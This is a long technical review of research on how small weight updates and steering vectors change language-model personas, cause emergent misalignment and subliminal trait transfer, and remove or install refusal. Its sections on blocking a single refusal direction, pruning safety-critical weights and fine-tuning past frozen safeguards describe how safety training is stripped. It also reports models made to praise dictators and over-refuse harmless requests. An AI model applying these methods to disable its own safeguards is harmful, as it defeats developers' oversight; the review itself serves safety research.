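The update's small size doesn't show that the model's persona changed. If the untrained model would have succeeded whenever it "tried", the adapter changed the model's disposition to use a skill it already had. That can happen without a change of persona, since a rude character and a polite one can both work through a problem step by step. Evidence of a new persona would have to come from behavior outside math, such as the model's tone or values in ordinary conversation, but Morris and colleagues measured only math scores.

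An auditor who assumed that every tiny update was a persona change would therefore make a serious mistake. An update as small as the 26 bytes that improved this model's math could unlock a dangerous skill in another model without changing its persona.

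## Persona changes from single directions and rank-one adapters

Researchers studying how personas change have found that many character traits each correspond to a single direction in a model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token. A very small update might therefore be enough to change a trait.

### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen and colleagues developed the method in 2025 for chat models, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models. For a trait such as "evil", it works as follows:

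1. Write some instructions that bring the trait out and others that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Have a second model score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail on either.
4. At one layer, average the activations over the remaining answers, separately for the two kinds of instruction, and subtract one average from the other.

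$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Subtracting the average activations roughly cancels out what the two groups of answers share, such as grammar and subject matter. If activations had only two entries, averaging (5, 2) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, the vector would be (4, 0).

To steer the model, the experimenters add a multiple of $v$ to its activations at that layer as it writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

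Here $\mu$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength of the push as a fraction of $\mu$. To monitor the model, Chen and colleagues measured how far its activations point along $v$. A rise during fine-tuning suggests that the model is taking on the trait. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) note in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that Chen and colleagues also used this measurement to screen training data, since examples whose activations point strongly along a trait's vector are likely to push a model toward that trait.

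Steering with a persona vector can't teach a model a new trait. The experimenters supply only a short description of the trait, and the model writes all the text from which they compute the vector. If the steering works, the trait was already latent in the model, no matter how many numbers the vector contains.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also traced how early these directions form. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Olmo3-7B. Usable vectors appeared 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and vectors from very early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor barely worked by the end of pretraining. The directions also kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about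 0.3 with their final versions (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results. These results suggest that the directions for these traits form during pretraining, which experiments that start from a post-trained model can't show.

### How many dimensions personas take up

A single vector can capture a trait, but a persona combines many traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, using five versions of the role's instructions, and the researchers averaged its activations to get a vector for the role. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70%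 of the variation among roles.

The first direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lay at one end, and characters such as bard and ghost lay at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end. When Lu and colleagues steered a model away from the Assistant, it took on other identities more readily, and stronger steering often gave it a mystical, theatrical style.

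For Gemma 2 27B, the analysis could be repeated on the base model, and the main directions were nearly identical to those in the post-trained model. The post-trained model had written the answers for this test, so the result shows that the base model distinguishes the same characters when it reads them, but not that it would write them in the same way.

The figure of 4 to 19 depends partly on the method. The 70% threshold is a convention, like the 90% threshold for intrinsic dimension, and a more varied list of roles might have needed more directions. In ordinary conversations, the persona directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the text's topic and phrasing.

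In a persona space of 19 dimensions, one direction can in principle lead from the Assistant to any other persona, just as a single arrow can connect any two points in a three-dimensional room. A change of persona therefore doesn't necessarily need rank 19. Choosing the destination takes only 95 bits if there are 32 possible positions along each of the 19 directions. A higher rank is more likely to help when the change has to depend on context, as in a model that should be rude to some users and polite to others.

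### A style from one new word

Some style changes leave every weight matrix unchanged. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Mistral 7B Instruct and trained only its embedding, the 4,096 numbers that represent it in the model. They trained one word on answers of under 50 words and another, "~kidmode", on answers for grade-school children. A user could then end a question with "Give me a ~kidmode answer." For comparison, they trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on the same answers.

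| Method | Trained parameters | Average words per answer | Child-friendliness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 303 | 3.0 |
| Written instructions | 0 | 55 | 6.9 |
| New word | 4,096 | 53 | 6.1 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 3,407,872 | 346 | 5.7 |
| Training examples | – | 41 | 7.5 |

The table's comparison is unfair to LoRA. Some LoRA answers repeated text until they hit the length limit, which inflated their average length, and the median was 76 words. Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods and did not tune them for LoRA.

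The written instructions are the best evidence that the styles were latent. Without any training, they produced answers that were almost as short as those the new word produced, and more child-friendly. The parameter count is weaker evidence. Tan and colleagues measured 0.19 bits per parameter for prompt tuning, which also trains input vectors. At that rate, 4,096 parameters could hold about 780 bits, enough for nearly 60 prices from the earlier price list. Short and child-friendly answers are only styles, and a change of persona would have to show up in values and conduct on subjects outside the training data.

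### Emergent misalignment from a rank-one adapter

Fine-tuning on a single subject can cause such a change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The flaws alone therefore don't explain the effect, and the apparent intent behind them seems to matter. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

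*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters and in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Soligo and colleagues then extracted a direction from a rank-1 fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used it to steer the original model, and removed it from that fine-tune and two others of the same model.

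Nadaf compared three of the models that Turner and colleagues released, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The three fine-tunes shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 versus 0.11 for random adapters of the same size.

A model can fit the bad medical advice by becoming harmful in general or only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues argue that the change is broad because training finds the general solution more easily. They found that the general solution reaches a lower loss, and they had to add a penalty for departing from the original model to get the narrow one.

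The structure of a rank-1 adapter suggests why the general solution could be easier to learn. For a general change, the row applied to the input can respond to something present in almost any conversation, whereas a narrow change requires it to respond only to medical questions. If every training example is about medicine, being that selective doesn't reduce the training loss.

### One misaligned persona or several

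How similar the personas from different datasets appear depends on how researchers measure similarity. Drake and Eberstadt extracted directions from Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of harmful advice about medicine, finance and sports. They compared the directions after whitening, a rescaling that stops directions in which activations always vary a lot from dominating the result. The similarity between code and medicine was 0.27, and the other five pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.12. Whitening lowered the similarity between finance and sports from 0.57 to 0.04. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain such low values, because repeated runs on the insecure code gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

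Vetter and colleagues found several directions that each cause misalignment on their own. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large number of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They chose about 30 candidate features in each of four models and steered aligned models with one feature at a time. A fifth of the candidates caused misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did. The strongest candidate, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful data.

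The resulting characters also differed. On the same prompt, three features in Gemma 2 9B produced, respectively, megalomania, rigid moral rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilization. A rank-1 adapter that makes a model misaligned may therefore select one of several harmful characters, which a single misalignment score cannot distinguish.

### A subspace found before the fine-tuning

The low rank of an adapter doesn't show whether its direction meant anything to the model before training. The ROME editing method also makes a rank-one change, and it can install a fact that the model did not have. Nadaf tested for a prior disposition more directly, by identifying a set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning:

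1. Have the model write an answer under neutral instructions.
2. Have it read the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful.
3. Subtract the two sets of activations. The words are identical, so the difference comes from what the model has been told about the speaker.
4. Repeat this for many answers in a subject area, and keep the four directions that best capture the differences.

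Nadaf did this for four unrelated subject areas. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random subspaces of the same size would overlap by less than 0.001. Most of the shared part also lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

To remove a subspace during fine-tuning, Nadaf subtracted the part of each activation vector that lay inside it:

$$h \leftarrow h - VV^{\top}h$$

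The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Nadaf also did the reverse, adding the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had received no harmful training.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tune | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
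| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random vector added | 0% |

Adding the persona subspace at increasing strengths raised the rate from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent.

This is better evidence for a prior disposition than low rank alone. Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance, using only the model's responses to two descriptions of a speaker. No harmful fine-tuning contributed to the 45.4%, so the original model must already have been able to behave this way. The removal experiment connects that disposition to fine-tuning, since the misalignment didn't form when the subspace was unavailable.

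The removal result is less conclusive than the drop to zero suggests. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to zero. Removing the subspace may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, so that it couldn't learn the narrow behavior either. Nadaf also did not match the random subspace to the removed one on how much of the model's normal activity each carries. If the random subspace carries much less, it is a weak control. When Nadaf let the fine-tuning run normally and removed the subspace only as the finished model answered, misalignment fell by just 36%. The trained behavior may not depend on this subspace alone, or removal at that stage may be less effective.

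Nadaf tested only one post-trained model, so the experiments do not show whether the disposition dates from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt provide some evidence that it does. They took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. This had a small but specific effect, making 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

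They also found that steering a model away from the direction during training can make it more misaligned. When they did this throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Steering with random directions did not raise the rate. Their steering makes the activation along the direction negative, whereas Nadaf's method sets the activation along each direction to zero. A model steered this way may learn to compensate, and the compensation would remain after the steering stops.

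### Misalignment that fades as rank rises

A rank-64 adapter can make every change that a rank-1 adapter can. If rank mattered only by setting a minimum, a behavior that appears at rank 1 should therefore persist at higher ranks. Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code:

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
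| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The second column matters because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, and code answers can't count as misaligned here. Misalignment fell with rank in both columns. In separate runs with four random seeds, full fine-tuning produced only 0.34% misaligned answers.

The minimum budget is the smallest budget that reaches a stated share of full fine-tuning's effect. Full fine-tuning has almost no effect here, so the minimum budget is not useful.

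Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses an existing bad persona that happens to write somewhat insecure code. A larger adapter can learn the skill without changing the persona. On this explanation, a low rank makes the persona change more likely, as well as showing that the change needs few parameters.

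The evidence for the trend is thin. The table comes from one learning rate and one random seed, and in a separate comparison at rank 32, one of five seeds produced no misalignment. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. When Drake and Eberstadt tried two other learning rates, rank 1 still gave more misalignment than rank 64 wherever both adapters learned the task, but at the lowest learning rate the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. The rank-64 adapters also always fitted the training data better. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the trend to how far training goes, which depends on both rank and learning rate.

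Misalignment also depends on the training data. Bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned after full fine-tuning and 25% with a rank-32 adapter. Across four datasets, misalignment followed how much the persona direction mattered to the model's loss on each one. It did not rise steadily with independent ratings of how openly harmful the data was. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the model learns the persona when it is a shortcut to a lower loss.

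These models also show a weakness of monitoring with persona vectors. Drake and Eberstadt used two sets of text to measure how far the models had moved along the misalignment direction they used. On answers from the misalignment evaluation, the low-rank fine-tunes had moved toward the misaligned persona. On ordinary answers from the original model, they had moved slightly away from it, even though their behavior had become worse. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, with full fine-tuning lowest, so comparing models was more reliable than checking whether a single reading was positive or negative.

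### Hidden traits in number sequences

Subliminal learning gives a cleaner test of rank, because the training data contains no visible trace of the trait. Cloud and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2025. A teacher model is told to love an animal, such as cats, and then continues sequences of random-looking numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. Afterward, the student often names cats as its favorite animal.

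Much of this transfer depends on a single direction in activation space. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations along one direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations along nearly the same one. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference. In tests with 16 animals, the preference generally transferred if the animal's direction could steer the original model, and did not transfer for the four animals whose directions had no steering effect. This is what we would expect if training on the numbers selects a disposition the student already has.

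*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reported that transfer rises and then falls with rank. Preference for cats peaked at rank 8, and preference for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. But that comparison used one learning rate for all ranks. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. A student trained on about 25,800 number sequences named cats 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning.

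More data removed most of the difference between ranks. Only the lowest ranks picked up the preference with 10,000 sequences, but every rank picked it up about equally with 500,000, and full fine-tuning also transferred it strongly. The data had to be new. After 40 passes through the same 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still had a weaker preference than after two passes through 25,800. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which used 100,000 sequences and a model that handles both images and text, also found that the probability of answers with the trait rose by nearly the same amount at ranks 8 and 256.

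Feng and colleagues suggest that low rank favors simple solutions. A student with a large adapter and little data can memorize the sequences one by one. Memorizing requires a more complex solution with each new sequence, whereas adopting the teacher's preference helps predict all of them. If so, restricting a large adapter in other ways should have the same effect as lowering its rank. Indeed, when they penalized large weights, a rank-256 adapter transferred the preference at least about as strongly as an ordinary rank-8 one.

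The pattern was weaker when Feng and colleagues used preference training, in which the student learns to favor one of two existing answers. They selected pairs in which an instruction to love owls made the preferred answer relatively more likely. The trait again transferred more strongly with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning. But among adapters, transfer fell as rank increased on some datasets and stayed roughly flat on others.

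For each rank, Feng and colleagues report the learning rate that gave the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherently. This is the right way to test whether an adapter of that rank can learn a trait, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one. They also expect more complex traits to need higher ranks than a favorite animal does.

### When one direction carries a skill

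A steering vector can also carry part of a new skill, so a single direction doesn't always indicate a persona change. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) created a small neural network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others, a rule that can't have been in any pretraining text. They taught the rule to a teacher model using 50,000 examples. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday requests, after filtering out digits and words related to the task.

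The student learned part of the rule. Its answers explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's answers and 27% for the best simple linear formula. The student needed the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which are richer data than the usual experiment provides. When trained only on the teacher's text, it learned the answer format but not the rule.

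Dubiński and colleagues also trained a single steering vector directly on the task. It did as well as the student on new inputs within the training range, explaining 39% of the variation. Outside that range it explained only 11%, compared with the student's 29%. Unlike a persona vector, which comes from the model's reactions to instructions, this vector came from examples of an arbitrary rule, so it taught the model something. How researchers obtain a direction is therefore better evidence of what it does than the fact that one direction was enough. How well the result generalizes to unfamiliar inputs is also useful evidence.

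### Damage to the model's other personas

Both steering and the persona selection account treat emergent misalignment as a shift from one persona to another that leaves the model's other personas intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent distinct personas. If so, emergent misalignment involves a loss of capability as well as a change of disposition.

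One study had four models play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values, ten times for each question and character. It compared each original model with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and on secure code. After training on insecure code, the answers moved toward the ends of the rating scale. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the two extremes rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Characters also became less consistent, with a measure of how closely a character's repeated answers agree falling by 75% on average.

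Much of that inconsistency comes from fine-tuning in general, since the same measure fell by 60% after training on secure code. But when a character's answers varied, they mostly differed by one point on the six-point scale after secure code, and often by two or more after insecure code.

A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain the change. None of the models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors on a lookup task with the same answer format. In one of the Qwen models, the activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, most clearly in the last layers. That comparison used one training run for each kind of code.

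Costa and Vicente fine-tuned all the weights of the two GPT models and used rank-32 adapters for the two Qwen models. The pattern appeared in both pairs, so it isn't peculiar to small updates. They did not vary the rank, so whether a rank-1 adapter would leave the other personas intact is an open question. Measuring misalignment wouldn't settle it, because the scores measure only how the model behaves by default, not which other personas it can still play.

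## Removing and installing refusal with few parameters

Refusing harmful requests is a narrower disposition than a persona. Researchers have measured how small a change can remove or install it. The removal and installation results have very different implications for whether the model already had the behavior.

### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found that refusal largely depended on a single direction in the activations, the same kind of object as a persona vector. The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests but rarely refused once the researchers blocked the direction. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to describe the physical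 health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Blocking the direction amounts to a rank-one change to the weights, and it left general ability almost intact. The table shows the score change in percentage points for the largest model in each family. MMLU tests broad knowledge, ARC tests science, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
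|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only TruthfulQA fell consistently. Its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

The direction did not account for all refusal in every model. With the developers' default instructions in place, the modified Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of a second set of harmful requests, but the modified Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23%.

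### A few percent of the weights

Earlier that year, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models for the parts of the weights that refusal uses and other tasks don't. These came to about 3% of individual weights, or about 2.5% of ranks (fewer than 100 of the 4,096 in a matrix). Removing them from the 7-billion-parameter model raised its compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

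That loss is bigger than it sounds, because random guessing would score about 37.5% on these six tasks. Three offer two possible answers and the other three mostly offer four. Removing only six ranks left accuracy at 58% and raised compliance to 71%.

The 3% figure also leaves out what refusal shares with other abilities. A model has to understand a request before it can tell that the request is harmful. When Wei and colleagues removed the single rank that mattered most for safety, without preserving what other tasks needed, accuracy fell to 38%, about chance. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports no separate safety subspace in either weights or activations. The subspaces that strongly affected behavior amplified both usefulness and harmfulness.

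Fine-tuning can break refusal even when the safety-critical weights are frozen. Wei and colleagues froze up to 67% of the weights, choosing those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary instruction examples. The model then complied with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes around the old refusal mechanism.

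### Many directions that each work

Later work found that the single direction is one of many. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a cone:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular directions and the $\lambda_i$ are weights that are not all zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions, possibly because their activation vectors have more entries. But some directions in the higher-dimensional cones had little effect.

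A five-dimensional cone means that a great many directions can each remove much of the refusal alone, not that removing refusal takes five directions. Some of these directions also seem to work independently. Blocking one direction may weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that didn't affect each other at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, blocking four of them together matched or exceeded the effect of blocking the original single direction. However, the researchers optimized all the directions toward the same target answers, which makes it harder to tell how different the underlying mechanisms are.

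Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as a missing detail or a task they can't perform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Most directions from a single category removed few refusals in a shared test pool, and in Gemma none removed more than about 14%. A direction computed from all 11 categories removed 70% to 87%, depending on the model. The low figures for single categories seem to conflict with the paper's finding that blocking the main safety direction nearly ended refusals of safety-related requests.

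The mixed direction is still a single direction, so the newer results are consistent with the finding that one direction can remove most refusals. But they show that refusal has more internal structure than that finding suggests.

Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on whether the models refused. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, which might stress that the model isn't human or cite the law. Adding one direction can make a model refuse, but it doesn't teach the model which requests to refuse. At high strength the models refused almost everything, so their accuracy on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests stayed near 50%.

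### Breaking takes less information than building

A small change can remove a behavior that took a lot of information to learn. Suppose post-training teaches a chatbot to refuse questions about an arbitrary half of a catalog of 10,000 products. The chatbot has to learn 10,000 bits, one per product, none of which it could have known beforehand. If all its refusals pass through one direction, blocking that direction removes the entire learned behavior. An equally small change would be enough if the chatbot had learned almost nothing in post-training and had only become more willing to refuse.

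Removing a behavior by changing few parameters therefore shows that the behavior depends on a small part of the model's computation, but doesn't show how much the model had to learn to produce it.

When a small change removes refusal, the inference from small updates applies to the model's new answers to harmful requests, not to refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues didn't supply any such answers, and a single direction (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B) can hold little of their content, so the knowledge in them must already have been in the model. Together with the nearly unchanged ability scores, this means that safety training had kept the model from giving out the harmful knowledge but had not deleted it.

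Removing a model's refusals doesn't show how good its knowledge of the refused subjects is. General benchmarks don't test that knowledge, and the classifier that Arditi and colleagues used tested whether an answer was unsafe, not whether it was correct. If a developer had kept a subject out of the pretraining data, a model that stopped refusing would still have little knowledge of it.

A model that no longer refuses may still recognize that a request is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Even when an attack suppressed refusal, the model could still represent the request as harmful.

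### Refusal before safety training

Installing refusal is a better test of whether it was latent, provided we know how often the model refused beforehand. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates of 48% in the base version of Llama 3 8B, 35% in Qwen2.5-7B and 16% in Mistral 7B.

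They also searched each base model for a refusal circuit, a small set of units in the feed-forward layers that can produce refusals with the other feed-forward units switched off. Each circuit they found made up less than 1% of its model. On harmful requests from a dataset not used in the search, the models always refused with only the circuit's feed-forward units on, and never refused with only those units off.

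This is weaker evidence of a ready-made circuit than it appears, because the search used examples of refusals to choose the units. Llama 3 8B has about a million of these units, and there are roughly $2^{66{,}000}$ ways to choose 0.74% of them. The selection could encode up to 66,000 bits, ten times as many as the price list in the earlier example needed, so the search may have partly assembled a refusal mechanism from available parts. Independent searches of the same model also found circuits that overlapped by only 26%. The refusals that the base models produced without any intervention are simpler evidence that the disposition was already there.

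Yu and colleagues then confined safety training to one circuit. Compared with ordinary safety training, this lowered average compliance with harmful requests from about 5.2% to 2.9% with supervised fine-tuning, and from about 8.6% to 2.2% with preference training. Training the circuit also worked better than training an equally large random set of units, and the models kept nearly all their general ability. This fits the idea that safety training amplifies something already present. But even 1% of these models is tens of millions of parameters, many times more than a rank-1 adapter on every matrix would use, so the budget was too large to rule out new learning.

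### Installing refusal at low rank

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B for safety on up to 65,600 preference examples, then kept only the strongest ranks of the resulting change to each matrix. Six ranks per matrix, which is still about 15 million numbers across the model, were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers within one percentage point of the fully trained model's.

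Low-rank safety was more fragile in some cases than in others. After fine-tuning on math problems, the model trained on 22,500 safety examples gave harmful answers 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the one trained on 65,600. When Perin and colleagues amplified the same six ranks without adding others, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on one ordinary instruction dataset fell from 52% to 7%.

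Safety training often makes reasoning models worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful questions paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but lowered their scores in math, science and programming. Training only rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices made them about as safe and mostly kept their reasoning scores close to the original, with slight drops in a few cases and gains in others.

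On the 14-billion-parameter model, they varied the adapter further:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on competition math, and nearly the best on science questions.
- **Matrices.** Adapting only the up matrices worked as well as adapting all the feed-forward matrices, and better on programming. Adapting only the down matrices was clearly worse.
- **Layers.** Adapting 16 middle layers out of 48 was about as good as adapting all of them. Early or late layers gave worse results.

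The smallest of these adapters, at rank 1 on the up matrices of 16 layers, has about 303,000 parameters. That is enough to store about 90 copies of the price list, so we can't conclude from its size alone that refusal was latent.

### Why low rank can spare other abilities

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a linear regression model. The existing ability and the safety task are each a matrix that turns inputs into outputs. The informative parts of their inputs lie in perpendicular directions, but each task's inputs also contain faint noise in the directions the other task uses. Training starts from the matrix for the existing ability and uses only safety data.

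In the safety data, the noise has nothing to do with the right answer. Full fine-tuning therefore eventually removes every weight that responds to it, and those are the weights that the existing ability needs. A rank-$r$ adapter can change only $r$ directions. If the safety task needs $r_s$ of them and is strong enough relative to the noise, training fits that task first and uses the remaining $\Delta = r - r_s$ directions to erase part of the existing ability. The resulting error on the existing ability is at most about

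$$C \cdot \frac{\Delta}{\text{srank}(\Theta)}, \qquad \text{srank}(\Theta) = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}{s_1^2}$$

Here $C$ is the error of a model that has lost the ability completely, $\Theta$ is the matrix for that ability, and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the strengths of its directions, largest first. The ratio on the right is the stable rank, which is high when the ability is spread evenly over many directions. The paper calls this ratio intrinsic dimension, but it differs from the random-subspace measure. With three spare directions, an ability with a stable rank of 100 loses at most about 3% of $C$, while one with a stable rank of 5 could lose 60%.

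The theory predicts that low-rank safety training will work best when safety is simple and the existing ability is complex. The weight changes from full fine-tuning are consistent with this. They had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, even though rank 1 was enough for safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason, and found that LoRA no longer gave a good balance. They attribute this to instruction following being simpler than reasoning. But the model was also far smaller than the others, and they didn't measure how complex either ability is.

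In this theory, the starting matrix contains nothing about the safety task, but a rank-1 adapter can still learn it if the task itself has rank 1. The theory therefore explains why low rank works without assuming that refusal was already latent in the model.

### A better starting subspace

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, found that ordinary low-rank training could be improved. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that differ between safe and unsafe answers, and combined their directions into a low-rank subspace. Their method, SAILS, starts the adapter's $B$ matrix in that subspace and then trains as usual. All their adapters had rank 16 and about 0.2% as many parameters as the model. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

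| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.8 | 57.6 | 62.0 |
| Written safety instructions | 88.0 | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 87.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| SAILS | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| Developer's post-trained model | 94.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 |

SAILS and ordinary LoRA have the same rank and nearly the same parameter count, so the difference in safety comes from where the adapter starts and which layers it changes. In the smallest model, SAILS gave 96.8% safe answers when applied to four chosen layers and 92.4% when applied to all 26. A minimum parameter budget found with ordinary LoRA may therefore be too high. Wang and colleagues say that LoRA consistently does worse than full fine-tuning on safety, but in their results the two methods differ by less than two points, and LoRA does slightly better on Gemma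 2 9B.

The paper also proves that its method can find the subspace almost exactly, while a simpler method that returns a single direction always misses part of a subspace with two or more dimensions. LoRA training isn't limited to a single direction, so the proof doesn't explain the gap in the table.

Written instructions give the best evidence that safe behavior was latent, as they did for the child-friendly style. They raised the base models' share of safe answers by 29 to 37 points, about as much as full fine-tuning did. A short instruction can't teach a model to recognize the many kinds of harmful request in the test, so the base models must already have been able to recognize many of them.

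If a base model can already recognize harm and write refusals, safety training may mainly have to connect the two. A rank-1 adapter could do this if its row detected harmfulness and its column wrote the refusal direction, much as a ROME edit connects Pierre Curie to medicine. The connection would be either new or a stronger version of the one behind the base models' occasional refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test whether their adapters work this way.

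## What else changes the minimum rank

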